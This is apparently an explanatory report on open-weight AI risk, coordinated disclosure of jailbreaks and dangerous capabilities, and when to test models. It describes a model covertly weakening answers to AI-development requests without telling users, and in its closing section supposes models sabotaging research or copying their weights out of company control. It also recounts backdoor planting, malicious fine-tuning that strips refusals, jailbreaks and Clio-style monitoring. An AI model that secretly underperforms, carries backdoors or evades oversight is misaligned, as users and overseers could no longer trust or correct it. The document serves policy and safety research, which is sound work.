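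## What changes when a model's weights are published?

Once a model's weights are published, its developer can't end a preview, narrow a release stage or tighten a filter for copies that other people have downloaded. But anyone with suitable hardware can study the model using stronger methods than a hosted service allows.

### What people can do with the weights

Customers of a hosted service send requests and read the replies. People who have the weights can also train the model on whatever they like, remove its refusals, and watch or alter the signals inside it as it runs. Some hosted services sell limited retraining, but the developer chooses the method and can inspect the data. Through structured access, a developer can let selected researchers do more, but still on its own terms.

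A downloaded set of weights also stays the same. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-002, the model that Kojima and colleagues got to reason step by step, so outsiders can no longer repeat the experiment on it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this permanence among the benefits of open models, along with private hosting and safety research that needs the weights.

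Two security studies from 2026 used this kind of access to plant backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger activates. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor in a small open model from Alibaba. When they ran the model inside OpenAI's Codex programming tool, it disclosed a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor in the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In one experiment, they changed only about 0.02% of the parameters.

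Outside researchers had to be able to alter a model to show that these attacks work. A tester who only sent requests would be unlikely to notice either backdoor without knowing the trigger.

Published weights give researchers what Casper and colleagues call white-box access, but not the documents that would help them trace a fault to its cause, because developers of open models mostly don't disclose their training data. Researchers may also download an altered version, since people retrain, merge and compress models and pass on the results. These changes can weaken the safeguards without lowering scores on ordinary tasks. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check a model's cryptographic signature before they test its behaviour. Without that check, a researcher may publish a finding about an altered model as if it were the developer's original.

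### What the developer gives up

Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 hackers because their requests passed through its service. If they had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would not have seen their requests and would have had no accounts to close. An open model keeps its trained refusals, but AISI says these are often easy to reverse. Its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by simply trying again.

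Once a model's weights are published, its developer also cannot withdraw a hazardous ability that someone discovers later. On 29 October 2026, about two months after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the model could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish the code for a fix before users receive the update, and GLM-5.3 used such code to build attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. If GLM-5.3 had been available only as a hosted model, Z.ai could have trained a filter against this, as Anthropic did after Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. Because the weights are public, the most reliable remedy is for software makers to deliver updates sooner after publishing the code.

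Some developers offer a hosted version before publishing the weights, which gives outsiders a short time to test the model. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers tests of its hacking ability that the British and American institutes ran during those eleven days. The Decoder reports that K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin but beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block attack development or offensive operations. Moonshot then published the weights, according to TechInformed. Governments had learned what K3 could do before its weights were published, but any stronger safeguard that Moonshot adds to its own service won't affect the downloaded copies.

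K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. This keeps casual users from running K3 privately, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded criminal group or a state.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) accepts that publication is irreversible. The company, which has released two open models, proposes to move towards openness in stages and at each stage choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer can retreat from any stage before the last, when the weights are published. The company is also studying whether developers can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If they could, much of the problem would go away.

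Publishing a model's weights makes them available to defenders as well as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The slow patching after Project Glasswing supports Papadatos's point about speed. But defenders can't always use commercial models instead, because filters can mistake their requests for attacks.

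### Training a model to do its worst

A developer can try to find the worst case before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI did this in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its first two open language models since GPT-2. Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that refusal rates measure the released version, which a determined attacker will alter.

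They therefore altered the model themselves, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including finding errors that o3 had deliberately inserted into laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden string.

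They compared the biology version with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a copy of o3 that didn't refuse. They compared the hacking version only with ordinary o3, which rarely refused those tasks anyway.

The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On a test that requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused, while the altered model passed the approximate expert score of 20%. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. The results were less reassuring on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, where the altered model roughly matched o3 and scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

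The hacking training barely helped. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches. These are general weaknesses in working alone, a skill the model had already been trained on heavily. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

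OpenAI's threshold for concern is a level it calls High, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI published the weights after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the study and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High in either field, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models, so they underestimated those models and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. That is a safe mistake for a developer deciding whether to publish. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the software around the model was simple, so they may also have made the dangerous mistake of underestimating gpt-oss itself.

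Attackers can also use methods invented after the release. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training, but a worst-case test of GLM-5.2 would have needed to account for training close to it.

### Compared with what?

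Comparing an open model with other models matters because, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), it should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing technology. A model that explains how to grow a virus adds little risk if a textbook explains it equally well. They found that research at the time was too thin to establish the marginal risk for many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

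Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists:

1. State the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that exist without them.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against.
6. Set out the assumptions and uncertainties.

In the Firefox case, the threat is a criminal who turns a published fix into an attack. Skilled people could already do that, and installing updates promptly already defends against it. The $1,000 price is therefore weak evidence about added risk until someone compares it with the price of a human expert or a hosted model that does the same work. AISLE made a similar argument when small open models recognised flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding.

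How much an open model adds to attackers' capabilities depends on what they can already use. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse biology questions. Attackers couldn't buy that version, but the researchers used it as an upper limit on what someone could get through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. If jailbreaks are cheap, as FAR.AI found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this comparison is fair, and an open model of similar ability would add little. Attackers would gain a great deal from an open model that matched Fable 5, because Fable 5's safeguards held.

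Small additions can also add up to a large one, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn. As an invented example, suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say that its release changes little, yet after 15 releases the best open model is about twice as useful. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit, a level of danger at which they won't publish whatever else is available.

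Such a limit does much more good if most leading open developers keep to it, because a developer that holds back alone delays attackers only until a rival publishes.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, since later training may weaken a model's protections. It proposes deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. A new evaluation could warn defenders and inform later releases, but it can't undo the original release. The framework also asks for the most intensive testing of models that exceed the best closed models. This threshold seems too lenient on its own, because it rises as closed models improve. An open model could match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April, and still fall below the threshold if better closed models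 existed by then.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open model available that day, according to an index that combines many benchmarks, and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't clearly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled scores. By this lenient standard, the average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

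*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate, based on the number of days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general ability, from January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability, from January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter count |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
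| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro; Amazon Ergo | 93 days; 177 days |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

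AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking seemed to be closing. Epoch AI's October figure doesn't continue that trend, but it comes from different tests. The figure also casts some doubt on Anthropic's September statement that open models comparable to Mythos had arrived. A lag of six or seven months puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with models from January or February, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. On Epoch AI's measure, then, open models probably hadn't caught up with Mythos Preview by the end of the summer.

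The true gap in general ability may be larger than four months. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public ones, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. In hacking, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

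### How long a discovery stays ahead

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Any delay between the closed model's release and the discovery of the hazardous ability shortens that time.

If open models lag by four to seven months, a discovery made five weeks after release, as Heelan's was, would leave roughly three to six months before an open model had the same ability. A discovery made after four months, about when Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign, would leave three months at most. After seven months, people could already get the ability from an open model. Testing before release gives defenders more time, provided that the developer tells them what it has found.

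The average lag between closed and open models may not hold for a particular ability. AISI says its results don't predict whether open models will reproduce the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag also applies only to discoveries that need the closed model's greater ability. For example, the sentence Kojima and colleagues added to prompts improved Google's model as well as OpenAI's, and anyone who read the paper could try it on an open model the same day.

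Once a comparable open model exists, attackers can often afford many more attempts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. If each run had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be nearly 90%. The extra runs would help much less if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

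## How does a finding reach someone who can act on it?

A person who discovers a dangerous ability or a working jailbreak has to tell someone who can act on it without telling the people who would misuse it. Software companies have spent decades working out how to do this with security flaws, and most proposals for AI borrow their methods.

### How a report travels in software, and where it stops in AI

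Someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the product. The company's engineers reproduce the flaw, rate its severity and write a fix. The finder keeps the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and then publishes them. If the flaw affects several companies' products, a coordinator can tell all of them and arrange a single publication date. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. The deadline gives a company a reason to act, because the public will hear about the flaw even if the company ignores the report.

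Reports about AI models often get no further than the first step. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He wrote to the company's address for reporting problems with its models and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

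By their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak in August 2026. The two companies' biology bounties admit only selected applicants and require secrecy. Anthropic's newer channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much closer to the way people report software flaws. Anyone can use it without signing a secrecy agreement. They can warn other developers, and they can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, leave jailbreaks out of their disclosure programmes. Google directs people to the feedback tools inside its products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and nobody confirms having read the complaint.

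Even testers with good contacts have limited influence. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He says that companies listen to him but dispute the severity of his findings and set their own timetable for repairs. He and Barton-Cooper suspect that fear of lawsuits explains why some emails to companies go unanswered, since a written record that a company knew of a danger might help people who later sue it. That incentive is real, but they have no direct evidence that it explains any particular case.

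### Why an ability can't be patched like a bug

A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. A model's ability to break into computers is harder to remove because it depends on weights that also let the model write ordinary programs. The developer can train the model to refuse to help with break-ins, put a filter in front of it, restrict who uses it or withdraw it. These measures usually leave the ability in place, and each makes the model less useful or less available to legitimate users.

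Jailbreaks are easier to repair, though people disagree about how much easier. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report on Fable 5 supports them, since the company had a filter against the technique in under three weeks, but moving that quickly meant blocking harmless requests more often.

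A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, which makes reports harder to reproduce. If an attack works 3% of the time, a developer who tries it ten times has a 74% chance of never seeing it work and may close the report. With 100 tries, that chance falls to 5%. A useful report therefore includes the model's version and settings, the number of attempts and the number of successes. Even then, the developer may have changed the model or its filters before anyone reads the report.

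One flaw can also affect many companies. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) quotes researcher Ruth Appel calling AI flaws "transferable" because systems trained on similar data, or built in similar ways, often share them. Someone who finds a jailbreak under one company's bounty agreement may need to warn several other companies, and it isn't clear that the agreement allows this.

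### Protecting the people who look

Researchers who look for flaws in an AI system can lose their accounts or be sued, because leading companies' terms of service forbid much of what red-teamers do, such as getting past a model's safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses also made it difficult to open a new account.

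Fear of such treatment may do more damage than the suspensions. Longpre and colleagues say researchers pick milder topics, wait to see what others get away with, or share results only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which they acknowledge leave out anyone who gave up on the research.

One of the two promises they ask of companies is a legal safe harbour, an agreement not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's disclosure rules. In the United States, this would mean waiving claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, and under the part of copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, leave other people's data alone, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential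 for the agreed period.

With a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to penalise these researchers' accounts. This is harder because someone studying a model's answers about weapons sends much the same requests as someone who wants a weapon. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could set up an open appeals process and restore accounts it had wrongly closed.

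A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection depends on what people do, so anyone who breaks the rules or the law loses it. This is a good answer for protection from lawsuits, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards. It is weaker for protection from account suspension, because nobody can take back a dangerous answer once the model has given it. For the most hazardous topics, vetting researchers in advance looks like the better option.

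A company's safe harbour can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so testers remain at risk where producing certain images is a crime whatever the purpose. It also offers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, a right that Meta and Anthropic both reserved in 2024. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, but left the exact scope unclear.

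### A standard report and a place to send it

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group from Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions added two proposals. One is a standard report card, modelled on those in software security, to help developers reproduce flaws and decide which to deal with first. The other is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearinghouse for known flaws and what developers have done about them. Longpre told Stanford HAI that people were either emailing developers and never hearing of the flaw again, or shaming developers on social media.

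Public shaming can get a company to act quickly, but it isn't a responsible option for dangerous findings, such as a jailbreak for weapons instructions. Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests it classified as work on developing leading language models. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, outside developers spotted this within hours of the launch and protested. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to show users when the model was weakening its answers.

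Parts of the clearinghouse idea now exist. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws into the CERT Coordination Center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to respond. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind share information about jailbreaks, but how much they share isn't public.

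Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle the whole process. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period for repairs. It would then pay the finder from a fund supported by the developers and publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the repairs took. The published figures would be especially useful because people can learn so little from an unclaimed bounty alone. In the meantime, Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask companies to limit their secrecy agreements to harmful outputs and complete prompts, and to let finders inform governments and other developers.

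### Telling the people who can prepare

These proposals suit a flaw that the developer can repair. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) deals with abilities that other people need to prepare for. For example, if a model learns to attack power stations, its developer can't repair them. The paper uses "dual-use" for abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders.

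The proposed system has three roles. Finders include developers' own staff, contracted evaluators, government testers and independent researchers. A coordinator, preferably a US government office, collects and sorts their reports, then passes the important ones to defenders, such as government agencies, AI companies and the firms that make DNA to order.

In one invented scenario, a developer tests a model partway through training and finds that it can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which informs the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA checks the result and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in several industries so that defenders can patch them. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its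 attacks achieve very little.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much of this plan with private partners. The flaws that Claude found in open-source software were patched slowly, which suggests that the scenario is too optimistic.

The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts, who gave several reasons why a finder might keep quiet. Companies worry that a government office will leak their secrets. Employees and contracted evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements, and in 2024 they had no whistleblower protection. Checking an ability can itself be illegal. For example, someone who gets a model to work out classified nuclear information has received it without permission. Some abilities also have no agency clearly responsible for them. Health officials would handle a biological threat, but the coordinator itself might have to track the risk from a model that can copy itself to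 other computers.

The coordinator would need about 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report, which seems reasonable for claims that specialists have to check. But the estimate dates from before AI tools made reports so easy to write. Google's software bounty programs have since received a surge of poor submissions, and a government office that invited reports from the public could expect the same.

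The plan relied partly on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### Findings that nobody submits

Even a perfect reporting system depends on someone choosing to report. Criminals won't report what they find, and most ordinary users don't realise they have found anything, so developers also search their own records.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A Claude model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. A model names the groups and sorts them into a hierarchy, from broad subjects such as writing to narrow ones. Analysts can browse the result as a map without deciding in advance what to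 look for. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio identified the right category 94% of the time on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects the team already knew, compared with 5% for guessing. It normally discards groups that come from too few accounts, and a check on 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final output. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic removes some of those protections and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to individual accounts. It would be hard to ban anyone without this access, but it means that "privacy-preserving" describes Clio's use in research more accurately than its use in enforcement.

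Clio is good at detecting coordination. It found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, which turned out to be an organised spam operation, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In October 2024, when the company released a model that could operate a computer, staff ran Clio on conversations in which the model did so, looking for harms that their tests hadn't anticipated. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

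Clio is much worse at detecting rare events. A form of misuse that occurs once in a million conversations would probably be absent from a sample of 100,000, and a single example wouldn't form a group. Clio can't reliably infer what a user intends, and it can't show what they do with an answer. It also can't trace a task split between several companies' models, and it excludes some accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose contracts say that Anthropic will not retain their data. Tamkin and colleagues state that it cannot prove a harmful pattern is absent.

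Clio is also weak at discovering abilities because the published analysis groups conversations mainly by what people asked the model to do. Growth in a group shows that more people want help with a task, not that the model does it well. Heelan's discovery in the Linux kernel might have appeared as one more request to check code. OpenAI's automated audit of ChatGPT comes closer because it examines the model's replies for misbehaviour.

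When investigators confirm serious misuse, companies may describe it in a public threat report, as Anthropic did with the GTG-1002 campaign. Such reports show other defenders which methods attackers use, but not how common misuse is.

Some evidence comes from people instead of records. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that some former members said they would willingly use chemical or biological weapons.

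### The report that took Fable 5 offline

The Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 easily reached powerful people, but nobody had agreed on how to judge it or how quickly Anthropic should respond.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a way its researchers had found past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model,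 but it remained unclear whether Amazon had tested the model for that reason.

The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without explaining it, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both accounts could be largely true if officials pressed for a withdrawal without showing their evidence. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a possible narrow jailbreak.

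At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Older Claude models kept working.

Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Its tests later showed that weaker models could do the same, and that even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the only attack that had been demonstrated.

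Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response was badly out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and that defenders need AI models to answer them to keep up with attackers. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but her experience makes her a credible critic.

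A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access straight away. An administration official said other models weren't national security threats, because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

That remark explains much of the disagreement. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had got out of the model, while the official was concerned with what else the model could do. It is reasonable to worry that one gap in a safeguard may lead to a wider one, but by Anthropic's account the only requests that got through were ones it blocks as a precaution, which is weak evidence that a dangerous request would. Officials may also have had other reasons for alarm. Semafor reported that they suspected a China-linked group had used the same technique, though it was unclear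 what evidence they had. Anthropic said nobody had raised this in their talks.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. One person familiar with the events had already told Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime", under which no company would risk annoying the White House.

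Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, Anthropic would have received a written report, had time to reproduce the problem and known the deadline. A faster process may well be justified for a model this capable. But 90 minutes, if that account is right, is too short even to test whether other models could do the same.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic concluded that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It is drafting one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (for information only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes.

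| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | existing tools do the same | expert-level results, or much faster work by experts |
| Breadth | how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | a single software flaw | many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | how much work it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | skilled prompting and many retries | works on the first or second try |
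| Discoverability | how easily an attacker could obtain the technique | months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeping it secret | already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if, for example, a fix is unlikely soon or the jailbreak would be worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

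Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have counted as serious because it would have given attackers something new. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would get CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

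Based on Anthropic's evidence, the demonstrated part of the Amazon finding would also be rated CJS-0. The scale is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak a developer should fix first, but it is a poor measure of overall danger, because ratings will fall as open-weight models improve, even if attacks become more common and do just as much harm. Judging each open model only by the risk it adds has the same weakness.

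The comparison also has to be fair. If an assessor shows a weaker model exactly which lines to read, as AISLE did with Anthropic's showcased flaws, the jailbreak may look less serious than it is. Because the scores are added up, a jailbreak that gives experts a major new ability could also get a fairly low total if it is narrow, hard to use and secret. Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, but so far the assessor has usually been the company whose model failed. A shared scale makes the company's rating easier to challenge but doesn't ensure that anyone independent will do so.

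### What developers have to report

Governments have begun to require some reports by law. Under the EU's AI Act, companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk (broadly, the most capable models) must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

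California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires the state to accept incident reports from the public. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from their internal use of models.

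Both laws mainly require a report after something has gone wrong. California makes a partial exception when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But if an outside researcher shows in a controlled experiment that a released model has a dangerous new ability, and nobody gets hurt, the developer probably doesn't have to report it as an incident under either law.

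The US federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from 2 June, ten days before the order against Fable 5. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with CISA and the National Security Agency, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The clearinghouse is to work with AI and infrastructure companies to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the executive order expressly disclaims any power to license AI models. That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's talk, four weeks later, of approving one.

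Anthropic has promised to take part in the clearinghouse, to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publishing them. If the clearinghouse speeds up patching, it will help with the stage that most slowed Project Glasswing. But it is meant to handle software flaws, including those that AI models find. Somebody who discovers that a model can help design a pathogen, or copy itself to other computers, would still have to find out whom to tell.

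## When in a model's life should each kind of testing happen?

The earlier testers make a finding, the more harm it can prevent, because the developer loses some of its options at each step from the first training run to the public launch. A finding made after the harm has happened is of little use, even if testers report it promptly.

AISI describes testing a model throughout its life, at points where the risk is likely to rise. One point is when a model in training overtakes the best existing models on general benchmarks. Others come after release, when the developer adds a tool such as web search or lets customers retrain the model. Outsiders can also raise the risk of a model that its developer hasn't changed, for example by publishing a better agent program.

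| Moment | Who can look | What they can find | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | staff, and outside evaluators whom the company lets in | growing abilities, rewards that teach cheating | nearly everything, by stopping or going back to an earlier version, but not a theft of the weights |
| Before internal deployment | the same people | what the model could do with the company's own tools and data, and whether monitoring would notice | the decision to let staff use it |
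| Before release | contracted and government evaluators, red-teamers, invited bounty hunters | abilities of the nearly finished model, weak safeguards, likely rates of known misbehaviour | the launch, but not harm from internal use |
| At limited release | trusted partners | how the model performs on real work, and flaws in the partners' own software | access, but not what partners or intruders have learned |
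| After general release | anyone | unexpected uses, rare failures, effects on users, new jailbreaks | access to a hosted model, but not downloaded copies or harm already done |
| After an update or new tool | staff, returning evaluators and the public | abilities that the tool makes possible, faults that the update introduced | usually the update itself, as with GPT-4o's flattery |

### METR's case against waiting until release

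Developers and outside evaluators have traditionally focused on testing models shortly before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that this is too late, because a powerful model can endanger people who have never used it, even before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices make sense before a product goes on sale because the product mostly endangers its users. The same approach would suit AI if the danger came only from malicious customers or mass adoption.

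METR describes three ways a model could lead to harm before its release. Someone could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model for their own purposes, or the model could pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers the company doesn't control. A test just before release can't prevent any harm that comes earlier.

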